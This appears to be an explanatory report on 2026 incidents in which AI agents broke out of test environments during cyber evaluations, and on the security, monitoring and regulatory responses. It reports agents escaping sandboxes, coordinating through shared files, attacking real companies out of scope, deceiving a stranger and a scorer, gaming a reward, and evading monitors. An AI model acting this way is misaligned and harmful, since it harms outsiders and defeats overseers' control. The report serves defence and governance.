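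A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint of a model, but that doesn't show what went wrong in training. Anthropic had to go back in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It also piled caveats onto its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed. It had to infer from the model's behaviour what the training had taught, and it also lost whatever else the model had learned in those three days.

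Developers can also lose track of related checkpoints. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that staff had shut down all work with the family of internal models behind the Hugging Face attack. Six days later, it found another checkpoint from that family still in use.

The number of checkpoints also affects when outsiders should test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the argument because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the facts support it in this case. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a pre-release test would not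 have covered it.

### Authorised scope

An organisation hires a penetration tester to break into its systems. The two sides first agree on written rules of engagement, which list the permitted targets and methods. The tester may have open internet access and powerful tools, but can call the client when something is unclear and may face prosecution for attacking somebody else's computers. Much of the arrangement's safety comes from the tester's judgement.

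An agent usually has only its prompt to work from, and has to infer whatever the prompt leaves out. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents listed the systems in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. Often an agent also has nobody to ask. When GPT-6 Astra requested permission in AISI's simulations, it got an automatic reply.

The American agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about the task's scope and any rules of engagement. Anthropic now also asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. In Anthropic's own incidents, the claim was false, and the agents had to work out what the open connection meant.

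Clear instructions aren't enough, though. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope but carried on. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian government warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Looking for a way out

An ordinary program doesn't search its surroundings for weaknesses. A misconfigured firewall may cause no trouble for years because no program behind it tries the open route. One close parallel in conventional security is malware research, where researchers run the software in isolation because they expect it to spread. An agent in a hacking test needs similar isolation, but it also needs tools and enough freedom to do useful work.

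Evaluators had some warning of this before the summer. In March 2026, AISI introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they run. In April it described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on its own research platform. AISI had tried to hide where the agent was, but without leaving the sandbox, the agent worked out that it was at AISI, who one of its human operators was and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

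The American agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The number of agents is part of the reason. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out and 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. One success may be enough if that agent can tell the others, as OpenAI's agents did.

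### What carries over

Basic principles of conventional security are still useful. OpenAI concludes from its own incident that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access it needs. OpenAI's agents needed to download software packages, but their shared login also let them leave files for one another. Giving each run its own read-only login would have made their first message board much harder to create. The Australian guidance also recommends temporary credentials that staff can revoke quickly. Network limits apply the same principle to connections. The American agencies prefer a short list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for any traffic the task requires.

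Several layers of defence help only if they fail separately. Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of attempts to escape. If they are independent, only 0.1% of attempts get past all three. But if there is a 5% chance that one shared weakness disables them all, about 5.1% get through, roughly 50 times as many. OpenAI now stresses independence for this reason. It also wants to test its defences continually, because a series of harmless-looking changes can open a gap in an environment that was secure a week earlier.

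Logs have to cover more than one run at a time. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article from the cybersecurity advisory company IANS, recommends comparing activity across agents' sessions. A file left on a server may look harmless until somebody sees that 50 other agents have read it.

Incident response also needs a new category. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implied limits. The event doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into acting. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of a conventional cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, but an agent can also cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example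 by making an unauthorised payment.

The definition would have been useful in the summer of 2026. It covers AISI's case, where the limits were mostly implied, and would also cover the activity that OpenAI's staff discovered on 27 June but did not stop. If a rule had classified such activity as an incident, they would have had a reason to end the evaluation, even though no outsider had yet been harmed.

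### Were the incidents ordinary security failures?

If the incidents were ordinary security failures, better security would be a sufficient answer. If they were also alignment failures, the same models could cause harm wherever somebody gives them access for a good reason. The expected number of incidents in a set of tests can be written as

incidents = N × r × u

where N is the number of runs, r is the share in which the agent has a route to outside systems, and u is the share of those in which it misuses the route. With 10,000 runs, r at 1% and u at 5%, the result is five incidents. Security work mainly reduces r and alignment work mainly reduces u. Halving either one halves the number of incidents, and reducing either to zero prevents them all.

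Anthropic's case is the clearest example of an ordinary security failure, because the test environment was left connected to the internet by mistake. A routine check that the environment was sealed would have found the open connection, and an alert on unexpected internet traffic would probably have ended the runs early. Standard practice would very likely have protected the companies that the agents attacked. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had run a company-wide security effort since April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

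Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. A competent human tester who noticed the same thing would have stopped and called the client. A sealed network would have left this tendency in place and hidden it until someone used the model on a network that had to be open. Anthropic now describes the incidents as failures of both operational security and alignment.

Even the alignment problems may partly have ordinary causes. Anthropic has found that faulty training tasks, which a model can pass only or more easily by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and, in that time, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as misconfiguration. Some faulty tasks had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that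 such faults contributed to its incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause.

AISI gave its agents open internet access on purpose, and its network worked as designed. The agents had roughly the freedom of a human penetration tester, but without the written scope or a person's sense of what is off limits. Following standard practice for human testers therefore helped cause the problem. Blocking most destinations, as is standard for untrusted software, would have prevented it. AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

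The differences between models support the view that poor alignment contributed to the incident. All seven models had internet access, but Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs that went out of scope. The runs weren't independent, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but internet access evidently doesn't make every model behave this way. The missing instructions are also unlikely to explain everything, because few people would need a written rule against inventing several identities to pressure a stranger. In AISI's later experiments, Mythos 5 usually continued its attack even after many clarifications that the maintainer was real. AISI concludes that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that alignment failures also contributed to the incident.

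OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they got out in July through a flaw in the package server. The server's maker didn't know about the flaw, so no software update could have fixed it. However, the agents had already broken into the same server in June, and OpenAI's repairs did not include monitoring good enough to detect a second break-in. Agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious for another 11 days. Hugging Face locked the same agents out two days after they entered its production systems, so it was possible to detect them.

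Jake Williams, one of the security experts quoted by IANS, called OpenAI's failure to watch the server more closely "nothing short of negligence". That may be too harsh, since OpenAI did rebuild the server, remove the shared login and report the flaw it had found to the software's maker, but his underlying point seems right. OpenAI repaired the server as if a program had malfunctioned, whereas security teams that remove a human intruder watch for another attempt. Standard practice would probably have stopped the attack if OpenAI had treated its own agents as intruders in June. IANS's experts similarly recommend that organisations treat agents like employees with privileged access.

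On the alignment reading, such caution was necessary because OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, accidentally rewarded some of its cheating, and then given it tasks that may have been impossible. In the formula, a capable agent can raise r by making its own route, so r and u are no longer separate. A network that was secure enough for last year's model may not be secure enough for the next one, even if its settings stay the same.

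The claim that the incidents were ordinary security failures is therefore mostly right about prevention, since better isolation, monitoring and incident response would probably have protected the outsiders in all three cases. But it explains the agents' behaviour poorly, and it offers little help to someone who has to give an agent real access to use it.

### What the organisations changed

All three organisations announced changes to both their security and their handling of model behaviour.

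| Purpose | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep agents away from outside systems | Internet access only where staff can justify it | No internet by default in cyber tests, including partners' tests | Fewer outside connections and several independent barriers |
| Notice trouble during a run | Monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions | Live monitoring that blocks attempts to leave the test environment | Wider monitoring of models' actions and reasoning |
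| Reduce the causes of bad behaviour | Checks that agents can solve tasks as intended | Solvable tasks, a stated scope and stricter review of training tasks | More alignment training, and tests of internal models as well as released ones |
| Respond to incidents | Better decisions about risk during evaluations | An alert to a person when the monitor ends a run | A single process with levels of severity |

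AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made the three changes it promised in August (tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations) and could resume most testing. The NCSC supported the work, which AISI describes as a first phase.

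Anthropic paused its partners' cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. Before testing resumed, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept new requirements. Partners must verify that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. Before the real test, they should also have the model look for a way out, offline and under close supervision, because it may find weaknesses that engineers missed. The American agencies recommend similar checks, but only where an agent that goes out of scope couldn't harm critical systems.

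Anthropic searched recent internal tests of its unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. The company also added live monitoring to its higher-risk training tasks and made changes meant to avoid rewarding models for evading the monitor. Some of those tasks were still on hold at the end of August.

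OpenAI's plan covers four areas: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The new response times are the easiest part to check against what happened. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't start stopping the runs until 17:37. Under the new rule, they would have paused the work by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

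An agent can still do a lot in an hour. The attackers at Hugging Face averaged an action every 22 seconds. At that rate, an agent could take about 160 actions in the hour before the pause. OpenAI is therefore also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

These are mostly the organisations' own descriptions of their remedies, and it is too early to know how well the remedies work. Jessica Hebenstreit, another expert quoted by IANS, complained that OpenAI had offered other defenders little practical advice and missed an opportunity to fund a public working group on new controls. AISI has since taken up part of that task. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier models, and that risks now emerge during development, before release. AISI wants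 to work with companies, without imposing requirements on them, to develop shared practices that could later inform formal standards.

### Monitoring may become harder

Most of these remedies depend on noticing what an agent is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Unlike a conventional program's logs, an AI model's logs may become less informative because the model gets better at its job.

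In May 2026, AISI predicted that oversight would weaken unless somebody intervened. Its researchers then tracked properties relevant to oversight in pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this works less well if the reasoning no longer reveals what the monitored model plans to do.

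The incidents give mixed evidence on how much to trust such monitors. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI tested the monitor when it already knew what to look for, and staff had not stopped the evaluation after an alert in June. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed most of the suspicious actions. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that a model's invalid excuses could make monitoring harder.

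Developers can reduce this risk by running a second monitor that sees only actions and results, so that a plausible excuse from the agent can't mislead both monitors. Conventional network monitoring provides another independent check. In July, AISI's general security system detected the agent's unusual traffic without reading its reasoning.

### Realistic tests and safe tests

AISI gave its agents internet access because a test without it may understate what a model could do in a human attacker's hands, and an underestimate could leave governments and companies unprepared. Any restriction that makes a test safer may also make its results less realistic.

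The drawbacks of restricting internet access seem manageable for capability tests. The targets in a cyber range are inside the range, so an agent mainly needs the internet for software and information, and evaluators can supply much of both in advance. Some agents will need something that evaluators didn't supply, and their scores will be somewhat too low. Evaluators can state this limitation next to the score, as they do with a token budget.

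Even partial access can let agents escape. OpenAI's package server was meant to provide software without opening the internet, but agents escaped through it. Anthropic's default is therefore no internet access, and it will consider exceptions for unreleased models only if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of scope.

Live monitoring can lower scores in a hacking test because legitimate work looks like an attack, and the monitor may stop it. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops an agent once in every 10,000 harmless actions. It would end about 1% of runs that last 100 actions, but 17% of runs that last 1,900, about the length of Mythos 5's PyPI run. If evaluators counted those stopped runs as failures, a model that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time might score about 50%. The effect would be largest on the longest and most realistic tasks. Evaluators should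 therefore report how often the monitor stopped a run and check those cases by hand.

Testing agents also raises a question of consent. A penetration tester needs the system owner's permission, but the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive never agreed to take part in a test. More accurate scores are a weak justification for exposing such people to an agent without misuse filters, particularly when they can't know a test is taking place.

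The trade-off between safety and informative results is harder in tests of what a model tends to do than in tests of what it can do. Telling an agent exactly what is forbidden makes a capability test safer, but in a test of tendencies it hides how the agent would behave if a customer forgot to state those limits. Simulated targets protect real people, but models such as GPT-6 Astra often recognise a simulation, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

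Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes its situation as a simulation. This seems sensible, because Mythos 5 also described real people as part of a simulation. Good behaviour in a simulation is less informative, since a model that has detected the test may act differently outside it.

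## What developers and governments do with the results

Developers and governments use test results to help decide who may use a model and under what conditions. In the United States, the developer makes most of these decisions. When Anthropic finished testing Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it did not need a regulator's approval to release the model, but it chose to hold the model back.

### Claude Mythos: from restricted access to general release

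Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company still lacked safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems first.

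On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that both names refer to one underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

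Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the model had not become less dangerous since April, but the evidence about the safeguards had changed. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those runs. Participants in an external bug bounty did try, and found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

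A thousand hours of testing without a successful jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, that result is consistent with finding one every 330 hours or so on average, and ten people working full time would put in that many hours in about a week. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale, and began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect them.

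The safeguards also interrupt legitimate users. Anthropic reported that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. If they triggered in 5% and one session in 1,000 were malicious, 98% of the interrupted sessions would be harmless, even if the classifiers caught every malicious one. Security professionals are especially likely to be interrupted, because their work resembles an attack. In October Anthropic expanded its programme for verified professionals to three tiers of access, with less blocking for those who qualify.

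These safeguards are designed to stop people from misusing the model. The April and June decisions dealt carefully with misuse, the danger that Anthropic had measured best. To assess the risk that the model might misbehave on its own, Anthropic relied on an automated alignment assessment, which found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The following month, Mythos 5 repeatedly went out of scope on AISI's range.

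The US government intervened three days after the release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the government told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, on national security grounds. Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied, and later restored access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The government could therefore take a model off the market within days, but it used a trade power that restricts users by nationality and sets no standard for testing.

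### How safety frameworks turn results into safeguards

A developer's safety framework is a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model reaches them. The frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat hacking differently.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High: the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Safeguards before release |
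| Same | Critical: the model develops zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A review of whether the remaining risk is acceptable before release |
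| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | No formal threshold, although the policy lists cyber operations as an area to investigate | None set in advance |

Somebody has to judge whether a result meets one of these thresholds, because none of them is a test score. If the threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and the result is "6 of 10 attempts complete", they have to decide whether the range resembles those targets and whether the agent could have done better with a larger budget. Google DeepMind uses lower alert thresholds to leave time for this, so that a model gets a closer look before it reaches the level that matters. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra also depended partly on the company's own judgement.

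Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough takes at least as much judgement. The frameworks don't specify how many hours of failed jailbreak attempts are enough. OpenAI's policy also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, which weakens the commitment when competition is strongest.

A threshold therefore doesn't determine whether a model is released. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without citing any formal cyber threshold, while OpenAI released Astra after giving it the company's highest rating. Both decisions may have been right, but an outsider who knew only the frameworks and the scores could not have predicted them. The company that would profit from a release also interprets the results.

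### Who can require a test or a report

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its tests of unreleased closed models, and those of CAISI, depend on voluntary agreements with the developers. These tests include AISI's work on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5's safeguards, and CAISI's assessments under its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer can offer less testing time or withdraw. Open-weight models need no such agreement, since anyone can test them once the weights are public.

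Six companies also voluntarily signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The White House was nevertheless considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

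Binding duties come from individual American states and the European Union. Most duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and in New York, where the law is called the RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet duties under the EU's binding AI Act.

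| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Published in July 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any | No mandatory outside audit | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
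| Incidents during internal testing | Only in narrow categories, plus regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Categories similar to California's | Covers a model's whole life cycle, but its reach over models never meant for sale is doubtful |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

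The European Commission has the strongest power to require a test. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, demand access for that purpose and fine a developer that refuses. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a comparable power.

The categories of incident matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer, so a lawyer could argue for or against including the incident in this category.

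The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts. OpenAI identified its models' role on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, sooner than any of these laws would require. But its staff had traced suspicious network activity to the evaluation on 27 June. If that activity had counted as a reportable incident, a five-day deadline would have expired on 2 July, nine days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, one day after they entered.

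Laws that impose duties when a model is released can also fail to cover the most relevant models. OpenAI never released the model behind most of the attack and never intended to, although the Pennsylvania attorney general's office says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the company "released" the experimental model in July.

### California's suit against OpenAI

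California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The state argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation.

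OpenAI has confirmed many of the underlying facts in its own report, including the earlier warnings. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. That allegation fits poorly with OpenAI's report, according to which the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation.

The most important new information is California's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The undisclosed incidents could be minor, but outsiders can't tell, and the state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of them. California obtained the count through an investigative subpoena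 served on 30 September, after OpenAI's voluntary reports had left it out.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the new reporting framework (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't refute the charge that OpenAI kept testing after its own staff had seen agents break through its controls.

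The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which would make the total much larger. Even so, an order governing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties, and it would use a lawsuit to set rules that no legislature has written.

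Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites other cases in which agents acted without human control, including by accessing an Australian government health database and making a false report to the Philadelphia police. Neither suit's allegations have been proven in court.

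### Proposals for binding rules

By June 2026, the two leading developers had proposed different powers for outside evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release, whereas Anthropic wanted a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for government and industry to fund qualified evaluators and give them enough access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

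In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the labs. The legislation would also give the government power to block risky training and might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

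Extending oversight from release to training is the main advance on the June proposals. A power to block deployment would not have stopped the July attack, because the attack came from a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the message board in May, but OpenAI's own staff did notice it and the tests continued. Evaluators would also have needed the authority to stop the work, or a government contact who had that authority.

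*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can afford.

Sacks had made a more specific objection in October, to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system, and that Sacks expected this to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. A rough calculation supports him. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 7 million hours to reach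 10²⁵. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price falls as chips improve. California's threshold is ten times higher and is combined with a revenue test. Congress could copy both provisions and still require outside testing for the largest developers.

The broader charge of capture is harder to assess. Anthropic would probably find it easier than a small rival to host evaluators and write risk assessments. But a limit on using strong models to build stronger ones would first bind the leading companies, including Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei's earlier September plan. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether an industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race he proposes to slow. Sacks and Karpf both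 distrust Amodei, but Sacks's objection is a reason to narrow the law, while Karpf's is a reason not to let the companies design it.
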